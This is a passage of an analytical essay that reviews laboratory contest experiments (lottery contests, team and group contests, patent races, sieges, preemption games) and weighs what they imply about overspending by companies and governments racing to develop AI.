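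Bruner and colleagues report that impulsiveness was the most important cause of overspending in Sheremeta's study. Once Sheremeta took the other measures into account, spending on a prize of zero no longer significantly predicted spending on a real prize. However, people who do well on the test used to measure impulsiveness may also be better at arithmetic, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that someone was hasty.

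Bruner and colleagues used similar measures, but also collected participants' own reasons. After the two-player contest, they paired each student with a teammate for a contest against another pair. Each student suggested an amount to spend and wrote a message explaining why, before seeing the teammate's message. Two research assistants then sorted the messages by the reasons given.

The strongest predictor of spending was whether students wrote about winning without weighing the cost. Those who did had spent about 1.9 tokens more than others in the earlier individual contest, after controlling for their beliefs, test scores and preferences. Each correct answer on a six-question version of the cognitive reflection test was associated with spending 0.27 fewer tokens. Spending on a worthless prize did not significantly predict spending in the individual contest, although it did predict what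 students suggested to their teammates.

Bruner and colleagues read the messages about winning as evidence for joy of winning, but the messages could also reflect incomplete reasoning. One student argued only that having more tokens gave the team a better chance, which is true but leaves out what the tokens cost. The assistants put only 22 to 29 of the 188 messages in this category, and an extra 1.9 tokens from so few students accounts for only 11% to 15% of the total overspending.

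Many more students mentioned both costs and benefits. One assistant counted 139 such messages and the other, presumably using a stricter standard, counted 85. Since average spending was twice the equilibrium amount, many students must have considered the cost and still spent too much.

### Distorted odds and overconfidence

Specific biases could also produce overspending, but the two that economists have studied most closely have mixed effects. People tend to treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. In 2008, Eyal Baharad and Shmuel Nitzan showed that this bias could raise spending in contests with many players, because each player exaggerates their small chance of winning.

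Distorting probabilities would lower spending in most experiments, where players actually overspend. With the standard estimate of the distortion, two players would each spend about 0.13*v* instead of the equilibrium 0.25*v*. The same formula puts spending 43% below equilibrium with four players and 14% below with nine. It predicts overspending only from about 12 players, and a rate of only 15% with 15 players. Distorted probabilities could help explain why overspending rates increase with group size, but something else must be pushing spending up.

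Overconfidence can also raise or lower spending. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, model players who each believe that one dollar of their own spending has the effect of *k* dollars, where *k* is greater than 1. (They write λ for *k*.) If all *n* players are equally overconfident, each spends

*k* · (*n* − 1) · *v* / (*k* + *n* − 1)²

With two players, any overconfidence lowers spending, because each player thinks they are already likely to win and sees less need to spend more. With three or more, moderate overconfidence raises spending, because each player thinks their chance of winning is small but that extra spending could improve it a lot. Very high overconfidence lowers spending again.

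Suppose five players compete for a prize of 100 and *k* is about 1.53. Each believes they have a 28% chance of winning, when it is really 20%. They spend 20 each instead of 16, so together they spend the whole value of the prize. With the same overconfidence, two players would spend about 24 each instead of 25.

Overconfidence, like wrong beliefs about rivals, cannot justify spending more than a quarter of the prize, because believing that one's own dollars count for more is mathematically the same as believing that rivals' dollars count for less. It therefore cannot explain average spending in Lim and colleagues' experiment either.

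Santos-Pinto and Sekeris leave laboratory tests of their model to future research. Overconfidence may matter more in AI races than in lottery contests, where a computer applies a known formula and skill plays no part. AI developers have to judge how good their own researchers and ideas are. In the model, overconfidence would always attract more entrants, but it would raise each developer's spending only if there were at least three developers. It can also drive out developers who judge their chances correctly, so that only overconfident ones remain.

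### How much overspending remains after practice

Most experiments repeat the contest many times, so their later rounds show how much overspending remains after participants have gained experience. The survey by Fallucchi, Renner and Sefton gives separate figures for later rounds in several lottery contests, including experiments by Fonseca, Kong, Klaus Abbink and colleagues, Faravelli and Stanca, and Potters and colleagues (in Amsterdam). Kong grouped participants by how averse they were to losses.

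| Experiment | Players | Rounds | Overspending rate, all rounds | Overspending rate, later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potters and colleagues | 2 | 30 | 68% | 50% (last 10) |
| Fonseca | 2 | 30 | 100% | 71% (last 10) |
| Abbink and colleagues | 2 | 20 | 105% | 79% (last 5) |
| Kong, less loss-averse | 3 | 30 | 56% | 52% (last 10) |
| Kong, more loss-averse | 3 | 30 | 28% | 36% (last 10) |
| Faravelli and Stanca | 2 | 20 | 10% | 6% (last 5) |

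Practice usually reduces overspending, but in most of these experiments more than half of it remains. The remainder could reflect what people want, or people could be learning very little from 20 or 30 rounds of noisy results.

Fallucchi, Renner and Sefton's own 60-round experiment supports the second explanation, at least in part. Groups of three competed for 1,000 points. When participants in the lottery contest could see what their rivals had spent and earned, their overspending rate fell from 37% in the first 30 rounds to 13% in the last 30. When they saw only their own results, it fell only from 73% to 67%. In the last 30 rounds, 70% of the participants without information about rivals earned less than they would have by spending nothing.

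Participants with full information adjusted their spending mainly towards the best reply to what rivals had just spent, and less towards what the last winner had spent. Their spending was stable over the last 30 rounds, so more practice would probably not have removed the remaining 13% overspending. That figure is a more plausible estimate of the effect of joy of winning or spite than the median overspending of 72% in Sheremeta's review, though some of it may still be error. In the share contest, where nobody wins outright, participants with the same information still spent 19% more than the equilibrium amount.

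Rivals may not reveal the information that would help everyone learn. In a follow-up experiment, participants could spend money either publicly or privately, at the same price and with the same effect on their chances of winning. They spent the vast majority privately, and in later rounds total spending was still 79% above equilibrium.

AI developers might also have few chances to practise, in which case the first round of an experiment may be a better guide than the last. In the first round of the raffle experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues found overspending of 136% with the usual instructions and 89% with numbered tickets. Even if error is the main cause of overspending in the laboratory, it could still be a serious problem in a race that happens only once.

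## Whether companies and governments would overspend as experimental subjects do

Most participants in contest experiments are students who decide alone and spend a few dollars that the experimenter has just given them. AI companies and governments are organisations that spend much larger sums of other people's money, and their leaders usually chose to compete. When experimenters varied several of these conditions one at a time, some changes cut overspending sharply and others increased it.

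### Teams that decide together

In *Can Groups Solve the Problem of Over-Bidding in Contests?*, Sheremeta and Zhang (2009) compared individuals with two-person teams. Four teams competed for each prize, and teammates could message each other before choosing how much to spend. Teams spent 25% less than individuals, and their spending varied less. If the typical overspending rate is 72%, spending 25% less would lower it to 29%.

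Sheremeta and Zhang suggest that teams spent less than individuals partly because they were more cautious. Teams also made safer choices in a separate test with simple lotteries, and people who avoid risk spend less in contests. But Sheremeta and Zhang think the more important reason is that teammates learned from their discussions to spend less.

The experiment in which Bruner and colleagues collected students' messages supports the second reason. On average, the amounts students suggested to their teammates before any discussion did not differ significantly from what they had spent when competing alone. Being in a team apparently did not by itself make students more careful, so the saving in Sheremeta and Zhang's experiment probably came from the discussion. That fits the view that overspending is mostly error, because a teammate who notices the cost can point it out to the other.

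A large AI investment usually has to pass review by a board and a finance department, which should catch some mistakes. However, directors who share the chief executive's enthusiasm or owe their seats to him or her may object less freely than a student paired with another student in an experiment. Discussion also doesn't always make bidders careful. In an experiment with ascending auctions, where only the winner pays, teams stayed in longer than individuals and paid more.

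### Groups that compete with other groups

Contests between groups seem to give the opposite result. In *Inter-Group Conflict and Intra-Group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game*, Abbink, Brandts and colleagues (2007) set individuals against individuals, groups of four against groups of four, and individuals against groups. Participants at the University of Nottingham faced the same opponents for 20 rounds. In each round, everyone received 1,000 points and decided separately how much to contribute to their side. A side's chance of winning equalled its share of total spending, and each member of the winning side received another 1,000 points.

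The predicted spending is 250 points per side, whether the side has one member or four. A group member who contributes another point pays the whole cost but receives only a quarter of the group's benefit, so each has a reason to leave the spending to the others. But groups spent more than four times the predicted amount, and about twice as much as individuals. Individuals spent about the same against a group as against another individual, so the extra spending came from belonging to a group.

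Whether this counts as overspending depends on what we assume about the group's members. The prediction of 250 points assumes that each member cares only about their own earnings. If the four members acted as one, they would be competing for 4,000 points, and equilibrium spending would be a quarter of that, or 1,000 points. On average, the groups spent roughly that much. Towards the end of the experiment they spent about 640 points, which is 257% of the first prediction but well below the second. By the second standard, individuals overspent more than groups did.

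In another condition, members could punish each other after seeing what everyone had contributed. A member could spend one point to take three points away from a teammate. By the final rounds, groups with this option were spending more than twice as much on the contest as groups without it. Two competing groups together spent over three-quarters of the 4,000-point prize, or more than 1,500 points each, which is more than even a group acting as a single player should spend. Including the points spent on and lost to punishment, the two groups together lost more than the prize was worth.

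Sylwestrzak (2025), in *Overbidding in Contests*, found heavy spending without any punishment. In an online experiment with 222 people in Poland, groups of three competed for 3,000 tokens. The predicted spending was again 250 tokens per group if members acted individually, and 750 if they acted as a united group. Groups spent 1,371 on average, 83% more than the united amount. They spent slightly more, 1,466, when the two sides shared the prize in proportion to their spending, so removing the chance of outright victory did not reduce spending. Sylwestrzak also tested a default contribution of one token, which participants could change. This lowered spending to 1,176 when groups shared the prize but raised it when the winner took everything.

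In the 2018 review, Sheremeta gives two explanations for high spending in group contests. People cooperate with their own side more than a selfish person would, and some feel hostile towards the other side. Cooperation alone could only raise a group's spending to what it would spend if it acted as a single player, so spending above that must come from hostility, pressure from teammates or error.

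The united amount is the better benchmark for an AI company's spending on chips, because a chief executive can commit the whole company without relying on voluntary contributions. The individual prediction is more relevant to how many hours researchers work, or to a national effort in which many agencies and firms each decide what to contribute. In those cases, the experiments suggest that loyalty and social pressure would largely overcome the temptation to let others do the work. Pay tied to performance can do the same. Sheremeta reports that group members exert more effort when they share the prize according to performance than when they share it equally, as theory predicts.

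### Spending someone else's money

People who have just received free money may be careless with it. In *Endowment Origin, Demographic Effects and Individual Preferences in Contests*, Price and Sheremeta (2015) tested this with 216 Purdue University students, who competed in groups of four for a prize of 120. In equilibrium, each would spend 22.5. A third of the students received $20 as a gift. The others first spent ten minutes adding two-digit numbers to earn their money. Half of them earned 85 cents per correct answer, and the other half earned $20 for beating an undisclosed target of two correct answers.

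| Where the money came from | Average spending | Overspending rate | Average loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift of $20 | 43.2 | 92% | 13.2 |
| 85 cents per correct answer | 38.6 | 72% | 8.6 |
| $20 for beating the target | 36.4 | 62% | 6.4 |

Students who had worked for their money spent 11% to 16% less than students who were given it, but still overspent heavily. This modest effect is uncertain. The difference in spending between students given the money and those paid per answer was not statistically significant, and the overall effect of earning the money was no longer significant once Price and Sheremeta controlled for gender, religion and other characteristics.

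Participants also overbid when they bid something other than money. In *Contests with money and time*, Breaban, Noussair and Popescu (2018) ran an all-pay auction in which participants bid their own time. Everyone had to sit in the laboratory doing nothing for a set period, but the highest bidder in each group could leave early, while the losers had to stay for the extra time they had bid. Participants typically bid more than the equilibrium amount and ended up worse off on average, as they did in an equivalent auction for money, so having free money to bid can't be the only cause of overspending.

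The timing of payments may matter more than their origin. In an earlier experiment, Price and Sheremeta (2011, *Endowment Effects in Contests*) found that participants overspent significantly more when they received one large budget at the start than when they received a smaller budget each round. An AI company that raises several years of funding at once is closer to the first case than one that has to return to its investors every few months.

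Managers spend capital that investors provided, much as participants spend money that the experimenter gave them. But investors can refuse to provide more or replace the managers, whereas experimenters never ask participants to justify what they spent. Investors have good reason to monitor managers, because a manager who enjoys winning gets all the enjoyment but bears only part of the cost. Price and Sheremeta describe this as a *moral hazard*, meaning that someone takes costly actions because others bear much of the cost.

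The formula for joy of winning shows how large the problem could be. Suppose that a manager owns a fraction *s* of a company and personally values winning at *w*. If the company spends *x*, has a chance *p* of winning and competes for a prize *v*, the manager's expected payoff is

*s* · (*p* · *v* − *x*) + *p* · *w* = *s* · [*p* · (*v* + *w*/*s*) − *x*]

The manager spends as if the prize were larger by *w*/*s*. If all the companies have managers like this, the overspending rate is *w*/(*s* · *v*), compared with *w*/*v* for someone who owns the whole company. Suppose the prize is $100 billion and the manager would personally pay $100 million for the joy of winning. A sole owner who felt the same would overspend by 0.1%. A manager who owned 1% would overspend by 10%, or $2.5 billion in a two-company contest. A fixed joy of winning can therefore become expensive when shareholders pay for it,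 even if it would be trivial next to such a prize when people paid for it themselves. The same reasoning applies to officials who spend taxpayers' money, since they personally bear almost none of the cost.

This calculation assumes that nobody restrains the manager. It also leaves out what the manager might lose by failing, such as their job. That risk could make them either more cautious or more desperate to win.

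People who have earned their position, as many founders feel they have, may behave differently from people who received it by chance. In the experiment in *Why Can't We Be Friends?*, one player could make an offer to another to try to avoid a conflict. Pairs were 44% more likely to avoid conflict when players had earned their roles, because proposers who had earned theirs made larger offers. But when the offer failed, these proposers spent more on the conflict.

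### Large budgets and outside wealth

A contestant with more money can afford bigger mistakes, but may also care less about the prize. Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam (2019), in *The effects of conflict budget on the intensity of conflict*, varied the budget while keeping most other conditions the same in an experiment with 357 students at the University of East Anglia. Groups of three competed for 180 tokens in each of 25 rounds, and equilibrium spending was always 40. Students had a budget of 90, 180 or 540 tokens per round. In a fourth condition, the budget was 180 and students also received a single payment of 360 tokens (£10.80) that they could keep but not spend in the contest.

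| Budget per round | Separate payment | Average spending | Overspending rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | None | 46.4 | 16% |
| 180 | None | 69.5 | 74% |
| 540 | None | 45.9 | 15% (not significant) |
| 180 | 360 | 46.6 | 17% |

Random error can explain why spending rose from the first row to the second, because a larger budget allows larger mistakes, but it can't explain why spending fell in the third. Someone choosing at random from a budget of 540 would spend 270 on average, so error should have raised spending further. The separate payment also had a large effect, even though it changed neither the contest nor the amounts students could spend.

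Baik and colleagues attribute both falls to wealth. People who already have plenty gain less satisfaction from another prize, so they should spend less to win it. But wealth also makes spending less painful, and in standard models of risk aversion this second effect can be stronger. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, a common assumption, the paper's equilibrium condition gives spending of about 25, 32 and 37 at the three budgets. Unlike the students' spending, this predicted spending rises with each budget increase and never reaches 40. Baik and colleagues also acknowledge that a separate measure of the students' attitudes to risk did not predict their spending. The experiment is good evidence that contestants with plenty of money can spend less, but it does not establish why.

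If the pattern holds outside the laboratory, a technology company with large profits from other businesses might overspend less on AI than a start-up whose survival depends on it. Baik and colleagues suggest that conflict could be greatest in middle-income societies, but the evidence from real conflicts is disputed. They cite a 2004 study by Edward Miguel and colleagues, which found that falls in income caused by poor rainfall led to more conflict in sub-Saharan Africa. In 2011, Antonio Ciccone applied a different method to the same data and found no such relationship.

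Laboratory budgets also differ from real ones because participants cannot add to them. Price and Sheremeta doubt that budget limits would restrain real contestants, who can often borrow. An AI company that persuades investors it is close to winning can raise more money during the race, so it is not bound by the kind of fixed budget that limits the largest mistakes in the laboratory.

### Larger stakes and professional contestants

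Overspending in the laboratory costs participants very little. In Price and Sheremeta's 2015 experiment, the prize was worth $2, and the experimenters paid participants for only five of the 30 rounds. A typical student in the gift condition would have gone home with about $1.10 more by spending nothing all session. Few people would think hard for an hour to save that much, but a company deciding how to spend billions can hire analysts to work out the odds.

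How much larger stakes would reduce overspending depends on whether people tolerate losses up to a fixed sum or up to a share of the prize. Someone who ignores any loss below a dollar would behave almost perfectly in a contest for millions, but someone who ignores any loss below 5% of the prize would overspend at the same rate however large the prize was. Analysts at AI companies would also have much less information than laboratory participants, who are told what the prize is worth and how spending affects their odds of winning.

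One real, high-stakes contest was unusually similar to the laboratory version. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecommunications regulator, awarded mobile-phone licences by lottery before it began auctioning them. Abbink and colleagues cite an estimate by Thomas Hazlett and Robert Michaels that applicants spent about $400 million competing for licences worth about $1 billion. That is 40% of the prize, whereas two rational players in a lottery contest would together spend 50%, and a larger group would spend more. The comparison is rough, because the FCC's rules may have stopped applicants from buying as many chances as they wanted. Still, the estimate gives no sign that applicants overspent as students do in experiments.

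For most real contests, researchers can't make even a rough comparison. As Sheremeta points out in the 2018 review, they usually observe only performance, which depends on ability and luck as well as effort.

Business experience might reduce mistakes without making people indifferent to rank. In 2018, Michael Kirchler, Florian Lindner and Utz Weitzel compared the investment choices of finance professionals and students. Professionals who had fallen behind took more risk when they could see a ranking, even if it had no effect on their pay. Students took more risk only when their pay depended on the ranking. Participants chose investments rather than how much to spend in a contest, so the study doesn't show how much professionals would overspend, but it weakens the assumption that they care less than students about beating others. This difference could matter for AI companies, which constantly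 see their models ranked against their rivals'.

Skill in one kind of decision may not carry over to another. In Breaban and colleagues' experiment, participants who scored higher on the cognitive reflection test made better decisions when they bid money, but not when they bid time. Executives who are careful with budgets could still misjudge how much a lead of a few months is worth.

### Who chooses to compete

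Laboratory participants usually compete because the experiment requires it, whereas the leaders of AI companies chose to enter the race and investors chose to back them. Price and Sheremeta's 2015 review of earlier experiments suggests that people who choose to compete differ from those who don't, but not always in ways that raise spending.

Thomas Dohmen and Armin Falk let people choose between fixed pay and a contest. Those who chose the contest tended to be more productive, more optimistic and more tolerant of risk. Risk-tolerant people also spend more once in a contest, so this selection should raise spending. But Balafoutas and colleagues found that spiteful people and those who dislike inequality were less likely to enter. A race among volunteers may therefore involve less spite than a typical laboratory contest, which should lower spending.

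Gender differences in who chooses to compete could also lower spending. Women spent more than men in Price and Sheremeta's contests, but in most experiments they are less likely than men to choose competitive pay. In Morgan, Orzen and Sefton's lottery contest, however, women and men were about equally likely to enter.

Their experiment also shows that people who choose to compete still overspend when they could have taken a guaranteed payment instead. In groups of two and four, those who entered overspent by more than the medians for those group sizes in Sheremeta's 2013 review, but in groups of three they overspent by only 45%. Results vary too much between studies for these figures to establish that entrants overspend more than other people, but they give no reason to expect that entrants overspend less.

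The leaders of the largest AI companies have been through much stronger selection than volunteers in an experiment, so the average volunteer's behavior may be a poor guide to theirs. In Boosey and Brown's experiment, the 4% of students who spent most on a worthless prize spent about twice as much on the real prize as students who spent nothing on the worthless one. If AI leaders resembled that 4%, and nobody restrained them, the usual laboratory rate of overspending would greatly understate theirs.

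We don't know whether companies and governments resemble experimental subjects. Their public statements are weak evidence because they are easy to make. Hassabis and Amodei have indicated that they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused too, but they may have said so out of concern about the danger, dread of losing, or both. They could still have a strong desire to win if the race continues.

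### The likely direction

Discussion within a team has the most direct support among the differences that should lower overspending, and outside wealth had the largest effect in a single experiment. Higher stakes probably reduce it too, though the licence lotteries are only one loosely comparable case. Loyalty and punishment within groups most clearly raise overspending, at least where many people decide separately how much to contribute. Managers spending shareholders' money could raise it even more, but the evidence for this is a calculation, not an experiment with managers.

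These effects can't simply be added together, because team discussion and high stakes may remove the same mistakes, and having both would then help little more than having one. Discussion also might not restrain a founder who understands the odds and wants to win anyway. A well-governed company with other sources of profit would therefore probably overspend by less than the laboratory median of 72%. For a company whose founder controls the board and can keep raising money, the experiments give no good reason to expect a lower rate.

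## How people invest in races that unfold over time

In most contest experiments, people choose once how much to spend and then learn who won. AI developers spend over several years, and the models they release show roughly who is ahead. Theory predicts that this information reduces total spending. A developer that has fallen behind has less reason to spend, so the leader can also spend less, and spending stays high only in close races. In laboratory races, people tend to spend most when they are level or nearly level. But those who fall behind often keep spending when they should give up, and leaders cut back less than they should.

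### How a lead changes the stakes

In *New Hampshire Effect*, Mago and Sheremeta (2017) studied a race in which the first player to win two of three battles takes the prize. Each battle is a lottery contest, and players learn who won before the next one begins. The race can be solved by working backward from the last battle, and a prize of 128 keeps the figures in whole numbers.

If each player has won one battle, the third decides the contest. Both have 128 at stake, so each spends a quarter of that, 32, and can expect a net gain of 32.

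In the second battle, one player is ahead. If the leader wins, it gets 128. If it loses, it goes into a third battle worth 32 to it, so it has 96 at stake. The follower has only 32 at stake, because it gets a place in the third battle if it wins and nothing if it loses. In equilibrium the leader spends 18 and the follower 6, and their expected net gains from the second battle onward are 86 and 2. Winning the first battle is therefore worth 84 to each player, and each spends 21 on it.

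| Battle | At stake for each player | Equilibrium spending |
|---|---|---|
| First (level) | 84 and 84 | 21 and 21 |
| Second (one player ahead) | 96 for the leader, 32 for the follower | 18 and 6 |
| Third (level again) | 128 and 128 | 32 and 32 |

The leader wins the second battle, and with it the race, three times out of four. Those races cost the two players 66 in total. The others go to a third battle and cost 130, which is more than the prize, even though neither player has made a mistake. The average cost across all races is 82.

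If the players had to choose their spending for all three battles at once, each would spend 16 per battle, for a combined total of 96. Seeing each result before the next battle should therefore reduce total spending by 14. However, the players would spend only 64 in total in a single lottery contest for the same prize, so even in theory, a race with visible positions can lead to more spending than a one-shot contest. A race to two wins is more decisive than a single battle because a player who spends a little more in every battle gains a larger advantage overall.

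Mago and Sheremeta compared sequential and simultaneous versions of the three-battle race in the laboratory. As predicted, whoever won the first battle of a sequential race was more likely to win the race. But participants overspent in every battle of the sequential races, and they spent significantly more in total than in the simultaneous ones. Predictions about the direction of a change are usually right, but here theory had predicted the opposite. It predicted spending of 82 in the sequential races and 96 in the simultaneous ones, so the ratio of actual to predicted spending must have been at least 17% higher in the sequential races.

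Mago and Sheremeta suggest joy of winning and the *sunk cost fallacy* as causes. The fallacy is treating money already spent as a reason to spend more. A player who spent 21 and lost the first battle cannot recover the 21, so only the 32 still at stake should matter. An AI company that keeps going after a disappointing model isn't necessarily making this mistake, since the chips it bought for that model can also train the next one. Participants couldn't reuse what they had already spent.

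### Momentum and prizes along the way

A lead gives a contestant an extra reason to spend, called *strategic momentum*. Winning might also create *psychological momentum* by making the winner more confident. In 2013, Shakun Mago, Roman Sheremeta and Andrew Yates tried to separate the two in a best-of-three lottery contest. Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee report that the results supported strategic momentum. This suggests leaders keep spending because they have more to lose, and a rival or an outside observer could in principle estimate how much.

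Some of the contests in that experiment also paid a prize for each battle. Sheremeta's 2018 review reports that people spend more when these intermediate prizes are larger, and less when one player is further ahead. In the example, if every battle pays its winner an extra 32, the leader's stake in the second battle rises from 96 to 120, but the follower's rises from 32 to 72. The follower now wins that battle 37.5% of the time instead of 25%, so more races go to an expensive third battle. AI companies earn revenue from each successful model, which gives a company that is behind a reason to keep investing even if it doubts it will ever lead.

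### Patent races

In a patent race, firms build up knowledge until one has enough to claim the prize. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) ran 470 two-player races with 94 participants in Montreal. A player needed 16 knowledge points to win 20 units of experimental money, and players who tied shared the prize. In each round, a player could invest nothing, buy one point for 0.2 units, or buy two points for 0.8 units. If both invested, each gained an extra point, which represented firms learning from each other's research. Players could see their own and their rival's progress throughout.

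Kassab and Xie varied where players started. Some races began level and others gave one player a lead of two or four points. Long races started from zero and short ones from eight.

In equilibrium, players who are level always choose the expensive option. At a gap of one point, both should randomise. Once the gap reaches two points, the follower should stop investing, and the leader should move towards the target at the cheap rate. The table shows what participants actually did at gaps of two to four points.

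| Position | No investment | Low investment | High investment | Equilibrium choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points ahead | 4% | 45% | 51% | Low |
| 3 points ahead | 3% | 53% | 44% | Low |
| 2 points ahead | 3% | 24% | 73% | Low |
| 2 points behind | 21% | 18% | 61% | None |
| 3 points behind | 33% | 21% | 47% | None |
| 4 points behind | 53% | 16% | 31% | None |

Followers two points behind usually tried to catch up, and leaders usually tried to keep their lead. Followers gave up more often as the gap grew, and at gaps of five or more they made the equilibrium choice 94% of the time. Most attempts to catch up failed, since players who started ahead won about 95% of their races.

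Players invested most when they were tied, averaging about 1.7 points a round, compared with about 1.5 for leaders and 0.9 for followers. This ranking matches the theory, but tied players invested less than the predicted 2 points, while leaders and followers mostly invested more than predicted. Random error would produce the same pattern, because mistakes can only lower investment when the predicted amount is the maximum and only raise it when the predicted amount is zero.

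These deviations changed which races were wasteful. Kassab and Xie measured waste as the share of the best possible joint earnings that a pair did not earn.

| Start of race | Long race, predicted waste | Long race, actual waste | Short race, predicted waste | Short race, actual waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 38% | 27% | 17% | 14% |
| One player 2 points ahead | 0% | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| One player 4 points ahead | 0% | 14% | 0% | 6% |

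Races that started level wasted less than the theory predicted, partly because one player often pulled ahead and the pace then slowed. The theory also predicted that a two-point head start would eliminate the waste, but the head start removed only about a quarter to a third of it. An analyst who relied on the theory would therefore overestimate the waste in an even race and badly underestimate it in a race where one side has a clear but modest lead.

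An earlier experiment gave the theory less support. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2001) tested a model by Christopher Harris and John Vickers in which research results depend partly on luck. The model predicts that leaders will invest more than followers, but leaders in the experiment invested no more than followers who were not far behind. The race also did not come close to a monopoly as the gap widened. Players invested more as they made progress, including when they were level, but Zizzo could not explain why. One difference from Kassab and Xie's experiment is that their players always knew how much progress an investment would produce. When progress depends on luck, a follower has more reason to hope for a breakthrough.

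Players who are behind may also keep investing for reasons other than the hope of winning. In contests where one player moves after seeing the other's choice, second movers often try to equalise the chances of winning instead of maximising their own earnings, according to Sheremeta's review. This behaviour would keep a race close for longer than theory predicts.

Unlike the patent races discussed so far, those in *Understanding perpetual R&D races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2010) offered a series of prizes and had no fixed end. In theory, a small change in the rules of such a race can determine whether firms keep competing or one settles into a permanent lead while total investment falls. Participants reacted much less to such changes than the theory predicts, and in most versions of the experiment one player gained a lasting lead. Investment was highest when rivals were close together,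 and an early version of the paper reported that people invested too much on average.

Breitmoser and colleagues could explain most of this behaviour with quantal response equilibrium, a model in which people make random mistakes. They found little sign that feelings about rivals caused the heavy investment in close races. If they are right, people can invest most when they are level without particularly wanting to beat their rival.

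Kassab and Xie describe a 2018 experiment by Philippe Aghion and colleagues in which tougher product-market competition made firms that were level with their rivals invest more and firms that had fallen behind invest less. Fierce price competition between AI companies could therefore speed up a close race but help to end an uneven one.

### Sieges and tugs-of-war

In some races, the leader has to beat every new challenger instead of reaching a finishing line. Deck and Sheremeta (2012), in *Fight or Flight?*, modelled this situation as a siege, where the defender must win every battle to keep the prize and the attacker needs to win only one. Each battle is an all-pay auction.

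Suppose the prize is worth 100 to the defender and 50 to the attacker, and there are three battles. In the last battle, the defender can reduce the attacker's expected gain to zero by being willing to spend up to 50, which leaves its own expected gain at 50. Both sides therefore have 50 at stake in the second battle, and when stakes are equal in an all-pay auction, neither side has an expected gain. Since reaching the second battle is worth nothing to the defender, it should give up before the first. If the prize is worth 150 to the defender, then by the same reasoning it should fight, and it will win all three battles 31% of the time.

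Deck and Sheremeta tested these predictions with 96 students, each of whom played 20 sieges. Defenders with a prize of 150 won 41% of the time. Defenders with a prize of 100, who in theory should never have fought, won 29% of the time. Total spending was higher than predicted. With a prize of 150, the attacker's average spending was predicted to fall from 25 in the first battle to 12.5 in the second and about 8 in the third, while the defender's stayed at 25. In the experiment, both sides spent more as the end approached.

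In a tug-of-war, a player wins by getting a set number of battles ahead, so the lead can change hands many times. Deck and Sheremeta (2018), in *The tug-of-war in the laboratory*, found that people often spent less than predicted in the first battle but more in later ones, and that spending tended to rise the longer the contest lasted. We would expect this if people treated past spending as a reason to continue. Increasing the lead needed to win reduced spending more than cutting the prize or making players more impatient, although the experimenters had chosen changes that should have had equal effects.

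Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee report that practice did not narrow the gap between actual and predicted spending in the siege or the tug-of-war, although it does in most repeated one-shot contests. Kassab and Xie's participants, however, moved closer to equilibrium in the second half of each session, perhaps because they had only three options in each round and could see exactly what each would get them. AI developers face choices more like those in a siege or a tug-of-war of unknown length.

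### The rush to be first

Some races are mainly about when to act. A developer can wait and improve a product, but a rival may release first and take the market. Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2008), in *Preemption Games*, studied this choice with 72 students in California. Each student watched a line on a screen that showed the value of an investment opportunity. The value moved randomly but tended to rise, and the opportunity could disappear at any moment. A student who invested in time earned the current value minus a private cost between 50 and 80.

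Students who had an investment opportunity to themselves typically invested once its value reached about 80 or 87, depending on how the value moved. When three students competed and only the first to invest earned anything, they typically invested at 66 or 67. Competition removed most of the benefit of waiting, much as the theory predicted. The student with the lowest cost won about 80% of the time.

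Students' average earnings were close to the equilibrium prediction. In the early rounds they waited for a profit of about 7 to 8 points, close to the threshold in the best simple rule Anderson and colleagues could calculate. But they became more impatient with practice, which made competition more intense. The fitted trend implies that by the last of the 25 competitive rounds they were settling for about 4.4 points in one version and 2.7 in the other.

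The result supports the prediction that rivals make developers release sooner, but it is weaker evidence about wasted money, because students who lost the race paid nothing, while an AI company that loses has already paid to develop its system. Investing early also put nobody else at risk, so the experiment can't show whether people would hurry as much if doing so could cause an accident.

### Small leads and copying in AI

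Which of these results apply to AI depends on how large leads are and how long they last. If one developer gets far ahead, Kassab and Xie's results for gaps of five points or more suggest that followers will eventually stop trying to catch up. If leads are small, their result for two-point gaps, where both sides usually chose the most expensive option, is a better guide. If the leader keeps changing and there is no agreed finishing line, AI development more closely resembles the tug-of-war and the perpetual race, where there is less reason to expect spending to fall over time.

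Copying can reduce total spending in a race if developers expect it, because a less secure lead is worth less to them. In the two-win race with a prize of 128, suppose there is an even chance that the follower copies the winner of the first battle, which makes the score one each. Winning the first battle is then worth 42 instead of 84, so each player spends only 10.5 on it. The rest of the race becomes closer, and expected spending on it rises from 40 to 52, but the total still falls from 82 to 73. If the players don't foresee the copying, they still spend 21 each on the first battle, and the total rises to 94.

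Kassab and Xie's experiment can't show how copying affects investment, because the extra point for mutual investment was available in every race. Players did invest more in the round after they gained it, but they gained it only when both had invested, and people who invest in one round are likely to invest in the next anyway. The extra point also went to leader and follower equally, so it didn't narrow the gap between them. An AI developer that learns from a rival's published methods or finished product may gain much more than the rival does.

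The best reason to expect an AI race to cost less than one-shot experiments suggest is that developers can stop partway through. A volunteer in a lottery contest commits money without knowing how the rival is doing, whereas a company can see that it is losing and cut its budget. Kassab and Xie's participants cut their spending when they were far enough behind. In at least one laboratory war of attrition, where the player who holds out longest wins, people spent less than predicted, especially when the contest played out in real time. *Racing To Invest?*, a study of research spending by drug companies, also concluded that the most extreme predictions of wasteful racing probably did not describe competition in that industry well.

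There is more direct evidence against the argument that people spend less when they can see who is ahead. Mago and Sheremeta tested whether seeing the results of earlier battles saves money, and found that people spent more when they could see them. In the siege experiment, people fought on when they should have surrendered. Being able to stop saves money only if people do stop, and followers in the laboratory often don't until they are well behind. Followers in AI may hold on even longer, since they can hope to copy the leader and can earn revenue without being first. The fact that developers can see who is ahead is therefore not enough reason to lower the overspending rates estimated from one-shot contests. Lower estimates make sense only if a large gap opens that followers cannot cheaply close.

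## Whether a stronger drive to win makes an AI race more dangerous

A developer that spends more than the equilibrium amount wastes money but doesn't necessarily endanger anyone. The extra money could buy chips for faster development or pay for safety research. Contest experiments can't show which is more likely, because their participants have only one thing to buy. Whether a stronger drive to win makes a race more dangerous depends on what people will risk to win. Most work on this question is theoretical, though a 2026 experiment let participants choose between safe and unsafe development.

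### Joy of winning and the risk developers accept
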